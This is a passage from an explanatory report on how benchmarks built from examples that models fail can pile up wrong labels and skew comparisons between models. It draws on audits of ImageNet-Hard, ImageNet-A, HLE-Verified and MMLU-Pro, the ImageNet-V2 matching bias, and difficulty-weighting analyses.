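Zooming raises the share of wrong labels more slowly because it also leads the model to give many mislabelled images their official label. Among the images that ResNet-50 first got wrong, 90% of the correctly labelled ones and 78% of the mislabelled ones received the official label in at least one of 324 crops. The mislabelled images presumably did so because some crops framed an object similar to the one in the label.

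More accurate filter models also tend to collect a higher share of wrong labels. Wrong labels account for 18% of AlexNet's mistakes and 42% of the mistakes of the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. This is much the same finding as the curve, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes and so lets fewer images through. But it means filtering that was fairly safe with older models may not be safe with newer ones.

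### Where the prediction failed

To test the curve, Guo fitted it to screens that used the 66 classifiers, with slightly different values for each type of screen, and then predicted the error rates of other screens. The predictions worked well for two new groups of models, and were off by an average of 2.4 points for each group. However, those tests used the same ImageNet images. The table shows harder tests. Guo applied the rules of three published benchmarks to ImageNet, and applied three new screens to ImageNet-V2, a test set that Recht and colleagues collected. ImageNet-D is a benchmark of AI-generated images.

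| Images | Screen | Survivors | Wrong labels, predicted | Wrong labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-D's rule (four models fail) | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Hard's rule (CLIP fails on all 324 crops) | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet-A's rule (ResNet-50 fails on ten crops) | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | One ResNet-50 fails | 36.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
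| ImageNet-V2 | At least 50 of 66 classifiers fail | 20.6% | 33.5% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | All 66 classifiers fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The prediction for ImageNet-A's rule was far too high, apparently because that rule lets the model choose among only 200 classes. With all 1,000 classes, the same rule kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Excluding the other 800 classes makes the model choose the official label more often, whether or not that label is right. In the formula, c and f shrink together, so the screen looks much stricter but θ hardly changes.

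The predictions for the two stricter screens were too low on ImageNet-V2. By the formula, about 41% of its mislabelled images remained after screening with all 66 classifiers, twice the share on ImageNet. One possible reason is that developers have spent years tuning classifiers against ImageNet's validation labels, including the wrong ones.

The prediction was also too low for CIFAR-10, where only 0.8% of the labels are wrong. The strictest screens with the most accurate classifiers kept 13 to 36 images, and about half of those were mislabelled, because such classifiers rarely fail on a correctly labelled image. The curve is at best a rough guide for a new collection of images, so a benchmark designer would have to check a sample of what the screen keeps to estimate the real error rate.

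Hard questions about images are also more likely to have disputed answers. VQA v2 has ten human answers to each question, and Guo calls the official answer disputed if fewer than half of them match it. 19% of all the questions had disputed answers, compared with 66% of those that six models all failed. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, so this is stronger evidence of ambiguity than of error. AFLite may have a related effect, since people agree less often about the examples it keeps.

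### Audits of ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

Guo also audited ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A directly, because applying a benchmark's rule to ImageNet doesn't show how many errors are in the published benchmark. The published benchmark may have different images, and people may have checked it later.

About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, so ReImageNet's labels apply to that half. Of the 5,464 images that Guo could match and that had a clear annotation, 32% showed none of the classes that ImageNet-Hard accepts as correct. Taesiri and colleagues had estimated that 14.7% of their benchmark's labels were still faulty, though they may have used a different standard.

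One volunteer judged 200 images from the rest of ImageNet-Hard without seeing any model's answer, marked 57 as unclear, and found wrong labels on 41% of the others. The error rate was 34% for sketches and 66% for photographs from ObjectNet. The ObjectNet figure is hard to interpret because the photographers knew what they were photographing, so a label the volunteer judged wrong may correctly name an object that nobody could recognise from the picture. Guo estimates that 36% of the labels across the whole benchmark are wrong.

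The result for ImageNet-A was much better. The same volunteer judged 200 of its images, marked 60 as unclear and found a wrong label on 10% of the rest. The rate for ImageNet is 11.1%, or 6.5% for the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, so there is no measurable excess of errors. But with so few images, the true rate could be from 5% to 16%. Including the unclear images gives a rate of 7% if all their labels are correct and 37% if all are wrong.

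People checked both benchmarks before release, but for ImageNet-A they selected clear photographs, while for ImageNet-Hard they only removed doubtful ones, so any error they missed stayed in. This probably explains part of the difference, although ImageNet-A also has fewer categories, chosen to be hard to confuse. Checking may also have reduced disputed answers in AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool a model. Guo expected it to have more of them than VQA v2 but found fewer (10.5% against 19.2%), and its creators had removed questions that annotators judged invalid.

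### What correct labels do to the scores

About a third of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are wrong, and Guo tried two ways of correcting those in its ImageNet half. The lenient one accepts the original label and every class that ReImageNet's annotators found in the image. It raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%.

The strict one accepts only classes that are in the image, and covers the 87% of images that contain at least one ImageNet class. On those images, the same model's accuracy went from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance. It gained about 9 points because 26% of its original mistakes now counted as correct, but lost about 8 because 13% of its original correct answers now counted as wrong. Those newly wrong answers had matched the official label but named something that wasn't in the picture, perhaps because the model had learned from training labels with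 the same kinds of mistakes.

The ranking didn't change much either. The Kendall correlation between the original and strict rankings of 103 models was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. Label errors therefore undermined what the images were supposed to measure more than they changed the order of the models.

Comparisons between types of model may be more sensitive to wrong labels. Guo compared models' accuracy on ImageNet-Hard with the accuracy predicted from their ordinary ImageNet results. The 22 models that match images to text averaged 3.7 points below the prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with the corrected ones. However, many of those corrections came from AI judges. On the ImageNet half, where people supplied the corrections, these models improved from 12.5 to 8.4 points below the prediction, so they still did worse than predicted.

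### HLE-Verified

The failure screen for Humanity's Last Exam probably raised the share of wrong answers too. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed it, so f was about 19%. If each attempt was a separate question, 5% of the questions had wrong official answers, and all of those passed the screen, then about 27% of the questions reaching human reviewers would have had wrong answers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its official answer and the written solution. Several models also tried each question eight times, which helped find questions where they consistently disagreed with the official answer. A second group of experts then decided whether to accept each question unchanged. If a question had a fault that seemed fixable, two teams independently proposed repairs, and other experts chose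 or combined them.

This process left 668 questions unchanged, 1,143 revised and 689 uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not all the revised questions had wrong official answers. The teams repaired questions only in fields where they could check the result reliably, such as mathematics and chemistry. They left questions that depended on disputed conventions or rare expertise as uncertain, so an uncertain label doesn't mean a question is bad.

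One revised question concerns a technique in which a small language model drafts words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the drafts would be accepted if both models were the same. The official answer was originally slightly less than 100% of the time, because different calculation routines on a graphics chip can give slightly different results. The corrected answer is 100%, which is true of the algorithm in theory. An engineer might still defend the original answer, so even experts' corrections can depend on how they read the question.

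The table gives four models' scores on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the subset of these questions whose wording or official answer changed.

| Model | Original exam | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
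| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points overall, and of 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 on the whole exam, so if its score on the others stayed the same, about 26% of the text-only questions had a new wording or a new answer. Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same figure. Zhai and colleagues also cite a similar earlier estimate by Andrew White of the research organisation FutureHouse, that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

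As on ImageNet-Hard, the corrections hardly changed the order of the models, only breaking a tie among the seven with published scores. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 narrowed from 15.5 to 11.8 points.

The true gain may be somewhat smaller. Models helped find the faulty questions and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. If reviewers looked most closely at questions that models failed, they would have been more likely to miss wrong official answers that the models also gave. Correcting those answers would lower the scores, as strict scoring did on ImageNet-Hard.

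Wrong official answers also limit how high a model can score. If a quarter of the original questions are faulty, a perfect model that matched the official answer on only a fifth of those, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would score about 80%. The real limit could be higher, since some of the changes only clarified the wording. But Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% may be much closer to the maximum than it looks, unless the organisers' later replacements removed most of the faulty questions.

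### HLE-Diamond

The exam's creators have since released their own smaller version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. They cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities, according to Artificial Analysis, which now uses HLE-Diamond instead of the original exam.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1, all without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. The models may not know some obscure facts, or more of the official answers to the knowledge questions may still be wrong or disputed. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

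These results aren't directly comparable with scores on the original exam. Artificial Analysis had used only the exam's 2,158 text questions, while 272 HLE-Diamond questions include an image. Both the selection of questions and their answers have changed, so a higher score doesn't show how much of the increase came from the corrections alone.

### Finding and correcting the errors

#### Relabelling the survivors

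The most direct remedy is for people to relabel the surviving examples without seeing the models' answers, and to keep only those whose labels they confirm. Guo tried this with 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. According to both earlier relabellings, 444 of them showed only the labelled object. A separate group of 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444 confirmed ones, compared with 79% on all of ImageNet. The confirmed images were still hard, but the gap to the models' accuracy on all of ImageNet was 35 points rather than 57.

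The drawback is that few images pass. At this rate, a designer who wanted 1,000 confirmed images would need to start with about 113,000. The models' rankings also changed more than on ImageNet-Hard, by up to eight positions out of 36, though some of this is probably chance because there were only 444 images.

Reviewers can miss wrong labels even when the models' answers are hidden. Guo's volunteer could still see the official label, and accepted 4 of 14 labels known to be wrong. Asking people to name the object before they see any label might catch more errors, but this is difficult with a thousand categories, some as narrow as a single breed of dog.

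AI judges are cheaper but miss many errors. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On ImageNet images that had passed a screen, 86% of the labels rejected by both models were wrong, and the models found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they found only one of the 14 errors that the volunteer had found. The models could help people decide which labels to check first, but their approval is weak evidence that a label is right.

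#### Checking failures that look correct

If there isn't enough money to relabel everything, reviewers can start with failures in which the model's answer looks right, especially when several models confidently give the same answer. Gupta and colleagues looked at the MMLU questions that seven models all failed with high confidence and found that more than half had a wrong official answer.

Checking only a model's failures biases the result, however, because correcting them can only raise the model's score. On ImageNet-Hard, this check would have found the 9 points that the best model lost to wrong labels but missed the 8 points it gained from them. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the model's successes.

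#### Accepting several answers and reporting both scores

Some labels are incomplete rather than wrong. About two thirds of the correctly labelled images that all 66 classifiers got wrong show several labelled objects, compared with a third of all correctly labelled images. ImageNet-Hard allows more than one answer, but for 93% of the images that Guo matched to ImageNet, it accepts only the original label. Adding the other objects as correct answers would stop the test from penalising a model for naming one of them. The designers would also need to delete wrong labels, or models would keep getting credit for giving them as answers.

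Guo recommends that designers test their screen on a relabelled collection before release, and that developers report accuracy with the corrected labels alongside the original accuracy. Having both scores for the same questions helps readers tell improvements in the model from improvements in the test. GPT-5.2, for example, gained ten points on HLE-Verified even though the model had not changed.

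## How selection distorts comparisons between models

Even with correct labels, a hard test can be unfair to some models. Suppose the depot owns two badly set scales, one with its threshold at 21.5 kg and the other at 18.5 kg, so they are equally inaccurate in opposite directions. If the depot builds a hard test from parcels that the first scale got wrong, most of the test parcels will weigh between 20 and 21.5 kg. On a parcel of 20.75 kg, the first scale is right 23% of the time and the second 99%. The second scale looks far better only because the test leaves out the parcels between 18.5 and 20 kg, where it would fail.

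### Filtering with 18 different models

Phang and colleagues looked for this effect in 2021, using 18 language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters and four datasets: the inference benchmarks MNLI and SNLI, and the multiple-choice commonsense tests Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They filtered the evaluation data with each model in turn, using their version of AFLite, then tested all 18 models on every filtered set. They trained the tested models separately from the filter models, so a filter model and its tested counterpart shared only the pretrained model they both started from.

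Stronger filter models generally lowered scores. On MNLI, the strongest filter cut most models' scores from between 80% and 90% to 45% or less. Scores on the two common-sense datasets fell less and mostly stayed far above chance. The weakest models, however, scored slightly better on three of the datasets when the filter was stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak filter model keeps the examples that break those rules, while a strong one answers many of them correctly and so removes them.

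The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters scrambled the order. On the other two datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied with the filter.

Models did especially badly on sets filtered with their own pretrained base. None ranked higher than on the full data, and nearly all ranked several places lower, apart from the weakest, which could not fall further.

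Stronger filter models also kept more of the examples that people disagree about, judging by the labels that five people gave each MNLI and SNLI example. These examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for them and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of labels, since plain accuracy counts only the majority's answer as correct.

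#### Bias or noise?

Phang and colleagues write that the unstable rankings could mean either that filtered tests are unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining examples are so hard that models are close to guessing and small random differences decide the order.

Noise could have a large effect. Six of the 18 models scored between 89.6% and 90.8% on the full MNLI set, so small errors could change their order even before filtering. If a filter leaves 1,000 of 10,000 examples and accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, the standard error of a score rises from 0.3 to 1.5 points, which is more than the full range of those six models' original scores.

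But noise can't explain why models fell in the ranking when their own base model was used to filter the test set. A model in the middle of the ranking should rise by chance about as often as it falls, and none of these models rose. The filtered sets were therefore biased against models related to the filter, though much of the other reshuffling may have been noise.

They also tested the models on ANLI and AdversarialQA, whose examples people wrote to make a particular model answer wrongly. Again, almost every model scored lower on these examples than on ordinary ones. In the two rounds of ANLI written against RoBERTa-large, most models scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-large scored clearly below that. This evidence is more limited, because only two of the 18 models had been used to collect these datasets.

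### Why SMART filtering kept the ranking stable

SMART filtering also removes easy questions, yet it hardly changed the ranking of models. It differs from AFLite mainly in how much it removes. A question counts as easy only if all seven filter models chosen by Gupta and colleagues confidently get it right. Most other strong models get such questions right too, so removing them lowers every model's score by a similar amount, and the best models still score far above guessing on the rest. AFLite with a strong filter can remove an example because simple classifiers predict its label from one model's embeddings, even if other models would get it wrong.

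Requiring all seven models to agree also limits the influence of each one. When Gupta and colleagues used random groups of four filter models instead, the share of MMLU questions removed rose only from 43% to about 50%. They conclude that the method doesn't depend much on the number of models. However, this check measured only how many questions were removed, and different groups could remove a similar number of questions without removing the same ones.

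### What a filter model's own vote costs it

Many recent benchmarks keep the questions that few models in a panel solve. Li (2026) shows in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that counting a panel member's own answers in this selection can never raise its score on the resulting test, as long as the same answers are used for scoring.

Suppose a test keeps a coding task only if fewer than half of a panel of four models solve it. Model A's result matters only for tasks that exactly one of the other three solves. Such a task is dropped if A solves it, because two of the four have then succeeded, and kept if A fails. If there are 100 of these tasks and A solves 60, the other 40 enter the test, and A has failed all of them. If an equally good model with unrelated mistakes had taken A's place on the panel, 40 tasks would still have entered, but A would have solved about 24 of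 them.

To measure this penalty, Li drew random panels of models from stored results and compared a member's score with what it would have been if an outside model had replaced it on the panel. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the penalty was roughly inversely proportional to panel size, falling from 4.07 percentage points with eight models to 0.39 with 96. On MMLU it fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64.

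BigCodeBench has two versions of each prompt. When the panel voted with its answers to one version, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 on their answers to the other version, which wasn't used for selection. So about a third of the penalty remained when the prompt format changed. The rest came from weaknesses specific to the first format, or from bad luck on that run.

Models related to those on the panel also lose points. Li compared two kinds of panel, one in which four of the eight models came from the same family and one with only a single model from that family. Relative to similar models from other families, family members that had not voted scored 0.66 points lower on the tests from the panels with four. This effect is small, but it is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with nearly equal scores.

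#### MMLU-Pro

These panels were simulated, but Li also examined a real case. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight belonged to the Llama-2 family. Li compared the models' ranking on the original MMLU questions that remained with their ranking on all of MMLU.

| Pairs of models compared | Number of pairs | Pairs that changed order | Expected for random subsets |
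|---|---|---|---|
| Five filter models and 70 unrelated models | 2,775 | 261 (9%) | 16–39 |
| Only those scoring at least 30% on the surviving questions | 595 | 7 (1%) | 1–8 |
| A descendant of Llama-2-7b and an unrelated model | 770 | 315 (41%) | 1–9 |

The results support both of Phang and colleagues' interpretations, but for different models. Most of the changes in the first row involve models that scored close to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Among models clearly above that level, the order changed no more than it would on a random selection of questions. Models descended from Llama-2-7b, however, changed places 315 times, compared with at most 44 times on random subsets of similar difficulty with the same mix of subjects and answer letters. Across a larger group of 154 models, Li found 36 statistically clear reversals. In all of them, the model that fell behind was a descendant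 of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

The five models used for filtering scored 1.68 points lower on the remaining questions than unrelated models of similar overall accuracy. The penalty was largest for Llama-2-13b, at 5.36 points, while Yi-6B scored about a point higher than expected. On the questions as they appear in MMLU-Pro, with up to ten answer options, the average penalty was similar, at 1.57 points, but about one in seven random groups of unrelated models showed a penalty at least as large. People also reviewed the questions after filtering, so their choices may explain some of the difference.

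A hard subset doesn't always change the ranking more than a random subset of the same size would. BigCodeBench-Hard contains 148 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, chosen using model results. Switching from the full set to this subset changed the order of 935 of 11,628 pairs of models, and random subsets of 148 tasks changed the order of 615 to 975.

### Selection on luck

Suppose a language model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It answers them all once, and a benchmark designer keeps the 100 or so that it got wrong. By definition, its score on those questions is 0%. If it answers them again, it will get about 90% right, because it missed them by chance and they are no harder than the others.

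Most real tests contain both hard questions and unlucky failures. If pᵢ is the model's chance of answering question i correctly, its expected accuracy on a fresh run of the questions it failed is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ).

For example, suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is 95% on 800 questions and 70% on the other 200, which again averages 90%. The model fails about 40 of the easier questions and 60 of the harder ones. On a fresh run it would get 38 and 42 of these right, or 80% in total, so the kept questions are only ten points harder than average. Another model with the same chances but independent luck would also score 80%. Comparing that score with the first model's original 0% would show an 80-point gap between two equally good models.

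Keeping only questions that the model fails twice would reduce the problem. About 20 questions would be left, 18 of them from the harder group, and the model would get about 73% of them right on a third attempt.

Luck matters more in some tasks than in others. An image classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it is rerun on the same picture. Retraining it might change the answer, but a newly trained ResNet-50 still failed on almost all of ImageNet-A, so nearly all of the failures used to build that test were repeatable.

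AI agents, which take many steps to complete a task, are much less consistent. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) reports that the same coding agent often fixes a software problem on one attempt and fails on another. In a pilot with repeated runs, this inconsistency accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes.

Some kinds of failure are also more likely to repeat than others. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, ran every task three times. When an agent made a mistake in the data analysis, it failed in the same way on all three runs 52% of the time, compared with 36% for reasoning mistakes and 8% for problems with tools, such as a program that crashed. A test built from the failures in a single run would therefore include many tasks on which a tool happened to fail once.

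### Matching on a noisy measure of difficulty

Luck can also mislead designers who rely on people's judgements. The best-studied case is ImageNet-V2, which Recht and colleagues built to test whether image classifiers would do as well on new photographs as on the original ImageNet test. They collected photographs from Flickr, the main source of the original images, and tried to follow each step of the original procedure.

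Recht and colleagues also wanted the new photographs to be as easy to recognise as the old ones. At least ten online workers saw each photograph in a grid of 48 and selected every one that showed a given object. The share of workers who selected a photograph is its selection frequency. The researchers measured this for a sample of the original photographs and then chose new ones with the same mix of frequencies in each category. The average selection frequency was 71% for the original photographs and 73% for the new ones.

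Even so, classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new test. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking hardly changed, so developers probably hadn't just tuned their models to the old test. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the classifiers couldn't handle slightly harder images. On the easiest of the three new test sets from the first section, classifiers scored about two points higher than on the original test.

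#### Where most of the drop came from

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports a flaw in the matching and compares it to matching two piles of coins, one of two-headed coins and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and, from the fair pile, keeps only those that landed heads each time. Their recorded flips match those of the two-headed coins, but about half of their next ten flips will be tails.

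ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the doubtful pictures, while the new pool of Flickr photographs still contained many. If seven of ten workers selected a new photograph, it was more likely to be a doubtful picture that happened to be selected more often than usual than a clear one selected less often than usual. For an original image with the same count, the reverse was true. The new images were therefore harder to recognise than the ones they were supposed to match.

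Engstrom and colleagues show that using more workers reduces this bias. In a simplified model with n workers per image, a share n / (n + k) of the finished set has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. No finite number of workers removes the bias completely. The constant k is larger when the images in the pool are more alike, because chance then explains more of the differences between them. If k is 4, for instance, the share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40.

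Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image from both sets to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new images' average had previously been two points higher than the originals', but now it was 4.5 points lower. Both averages were higher than before, probably because the researchers paid workers more and screened them. Those changes are unlikely to explain the new gap, since the workers couldn't tell which set an image came from. The original data also showed the bias. When the researchers used some of the original workers' answers to choose images and the other workers' answers to check them, the first group's figures were two to three points too high.

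On average, accuracy on the new test had been 11.7 points lower. After Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new images to match the remeasured frequencies, the gap was 5.7 points. This estimate was still too large, because frequencies measured with even 40 workers are noisy. A standard correction, which estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave a gap of 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

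So about 70% of the drop came from images that were harder for people to recognise. Engstrom and colleagues couldn't determine what caused the rest. The cause might be another difference between the two sets of photographs, some tuning of models to the old test, or further bias, such as some workers being more willing than others to select any image. The classifiers did score low on ImageNet-V2, but the two tests were not equally difficult, even though the matching had seemed to guarantee that they would be.

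The correction also changes how models compare. In the original results, each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, which suggested that better models lost less accuracy on new images. After the correction, the figure was 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09, so this apparent advantage may not exist.

### Separating selection from scoring

The simplest remedy is to leave the filter models out of the ranking, or at least to list them separately. However, designers usually filter with the best models available, which are the ones readers most want to compare. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter models' scores to show how hard a test is. Li recommends that benchmark creators name the filter models and their families, state the exact filtering rule, and say whether the answers being scored are the same ones used for filtering.

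Researchers can sometimes avoid this by measuring difficulty separately for each model family, using only the answers of models from other families. *ReverseMath* (2026), which creates new mathematics problems by reversing old ones, does this in its analysis of why models fail. A benchmark could select questions this way, but each family would then get a somewhat different set, and their scores would no longer be directly comparable.

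Using several unrelated filter models spreads the penalty across them. In Li's simulations, larger panels reduced the penalty from a model's own vote, but not the penalty from other members of its family. It therefore helps to choose models from different families as well as more of them. Li didn't test whether such a panel ranks models more accurately. Adding filters also doesn't solve the problem of disputed labels, which Phang and colleagues found with nearly all of their filter models. Requiring every model on a large panel to fail an example can make that problem worse, as explained in the previous section.

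Fresh runs remove the effect of luck. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of self-improvement in language models, used eight runs per problem to choose problems that a model solved about half the time, then discarded those results and ran each problem another 128 times. The average success rate rose only from 52% to 55%, because lucky and unlucky results roughly cancel out for problems in the middle of the range. The rate would change much more for problems chosen because the model failed every run. Similarly, with human ratings, one group of people can choose the images and another can measure how hard they are.

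Fresh runs don't correct for the effect of lasting weaknesses, though. The scale with its threshold at 21.5 kg would still fail on most of its selected parcels, no matter how many times the depot reweighed them.

### Hard examples built by a rule

Designers can avoid selecting on failure by making examples harder according to a fixed rule. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, which allows a direct comparison. They studied language models as judges, which decide which of two answers to a question is better. GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of each correct answer by inventing a fact, reversing a logical relation, overstating a claim or omitting an essential condition. This produced 2,092 pairs, with equal numbers for each kind of error.

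One hard set contains the 245 pairs that at least one of seven judges got wrong. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro edited a balanced sample of 288 pairs to make each one harder, without using the judges' results. It added a minor flaw to the better answer and some correct information to the worse one, while keeping the worse answer's original error. This succeeded for 139 of the pairs.

| | All pairs | Chosen by failure | Built by a rule |
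|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 2,092 | 245 | 139 |
| Invented facts | 25% | 62% | 28% |
| Reversed logic | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| Overstated claims | 25% | 16% | 25% |
| Omitted conditions | 25% | 16% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy on invented facts | 97% | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on invented facts | 67% | 13% | 27% |

Choosing pairs by failure changed what the test measured. Pairs with invented facts went from a quarter of the set to nearly two thirds, while pairs with reversed logic almost disappeared. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, got about seven in eight of the selected pairs with invented facts wrong, so that part of the test consists largely of its mistakes. The gap between it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on pairs with invented facts was 30 points in the full set, 80 points in the set chosen by failure and 54 points in the set built by a rule. The pairs built by a rule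 were also harder for the best judge than the pairs chosen by failure, few of which had been selected because of its own mistakes.

On pairs with omitted conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 11 points below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in the first hard set, which was chosen by failure, but three points above it in the second, which was constructed. The sets had only 39 and 30 such pairs, so chance could explain the reversal as easily as selection could. In both sets, though, the judge with the best overall accuracy was not the best at detecting omissions.

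Building examples by a rule has its own risks. Gemini 2.5 Pro created the harder pairs and was also one of the seven judges. It came third, which is no obvious sign of an advantage or a penalty, but it might still be unusually good or bad at judging pairs it changed itself. Adding a flaw to the better answer could also leave some pairs without a clear winner. An independent model could make the changes instead, and people who haven't seen the judges' results could check that the better answer is still better.

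## Keeping a hard test representative

A test made only of hard examples can't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use, even if all its labels are correct. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. If a test contains the same mix of journeys that people made in a country last year, a car's average success on it is a good estimate of how the car would have done on those roads. Adding extra difficult journeys lowers the score, even though neither the car nor the roads have changed.

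A representative test is bad at finding rare failures. Suppose that on one journey in 1,000, a police officer directs the traffic by hand. A random sample of 1,000 journeys has a 37% chance of including no such journey, and a self-driving car that failed on every one of them would lose only about 0.1 percentage points on average. If those failures are dangerous, the manufacturer needs a test with hundreds of such journeys. Comparing two models also requires examples on which they differ, and a representative test may have few of them.

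An evaluator can often use one test to measure both accuracy on hard examples and overall accuracy in use, by including extra hard examples and correcting for them in the overall score. This requires knowing how the mix of easy and hard examples in the test differs from the mix in use.

### A benchmark as a weighting over difficulty

Sun and colleagues place every question on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). For two models, let Δ(z) be the gap between their chances of success on questions of difficulty z. A benchmark measures the average of Δ over its own questions, but users want the average over their target distribution of difficulties.

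The mismatch W is the average distance that questions would have to move along the scale for the benchmark to match the target. (Mathematicians call this the 1-Wasserstein distance.) For example, if half of the questions are at 0.2 and should be at 0.4, W is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Sun and colleagues prove that

|gap on the benchmark − gap on the target| ≤ L · W,

where L is the steepest rate at which Δ changes along the scale. Moving a question by a distance d changes Δ by at most L · d, and W is the average of those distances.

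Suppose models A and B are equally good at the easiest questions, and B's lead grows steadily to 20 points on the hardest. Then L is 20 points. MATH-500, the set of mathematics problems from an earlier section, has a mismatch of 0.164 with a target that spreads questions evenly over the scale, so its result can be off by at most 0.164 × 20, or about 3.3 points. B's lead on the even target is 10 points, so its lead on MATH-500 would be between 6.7 and 13.3 points, and B would still rank ahead of A.

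If B's lead instead rises from 0 to 20 points within a tenth of the scale, L is 200 points and the bound is 33 points, which is too large to guarantee anything. Evaluators rarely know L. To estimate it, they would need both models' accuracy at every difficulty, and they could then calculate the target score directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why a mismatch matters than for giving an error margin for a real benchmark.

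#### The case for a uniform target

If nobody knows how difficult the inputs in use will be, Sun and colleagues recommend a uniform target, which weights every part of the difficulty scale equally. Suppose B's lead averages 10 points over the whole scale, but nobody knows where it lies. If B leads by 20 points on the harder half and zero on the easier half, a test with 90% of its questions in the easier half would show a lead of only 2 points. A uniform test would show 10 points wherever the lead was. Sun and colleagues prove that only a uniform target guarantees this.

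They offer this as a default when there is no other information and don't claim it is always best. The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because an "average over the whole scale" already gives each part of the scale equal weight. The scale is partly arbitrary too. Each benchmark's easiest question is set to 0 and its hardest to 1, so one extreme question can squeeze all the others into a narrow range. A test that is uniform on this scale would probably not be uniform if we measured difficulty by failure rate. Above all, the argument provides no evidence about what users will actually ask.

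#### Progress that falls into a gap

A model might improve only on questions within a certain range of difficulty. If the benchmark has no questions in that range, the model's score may not change. Sun and colleagues prove that when the range is no wider than the benchmark's largest gap in difficulty, no statistical test is guaranteed to detect the improvement better than chance, however many times the evaluator reruns the benchmark. If the range is wider than that gap, enough reruns will reveal the improvement.

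This is a worst case, in which the improvement stops exactly where the questions begin. It couldn't happen under the item response model used to measure difficulty, because a more able model has a better chance on every question. Real progress can be uneven, but a large gap probably reduces a benchmark's sensitivity to progress without eliminating it.

### An audit of 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues measured both problems in 25 benchmarks from seven fields, including mathematics, coding and medicine. For most benchmarks, they estimated difficulty by running 12 language models, with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, up to 32 times on each question. For benchmarks of AI agents, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. The table shows seven of the benchmarks.

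| Benchmark | Questions | Mismatch with a uniform target | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME26 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
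| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |

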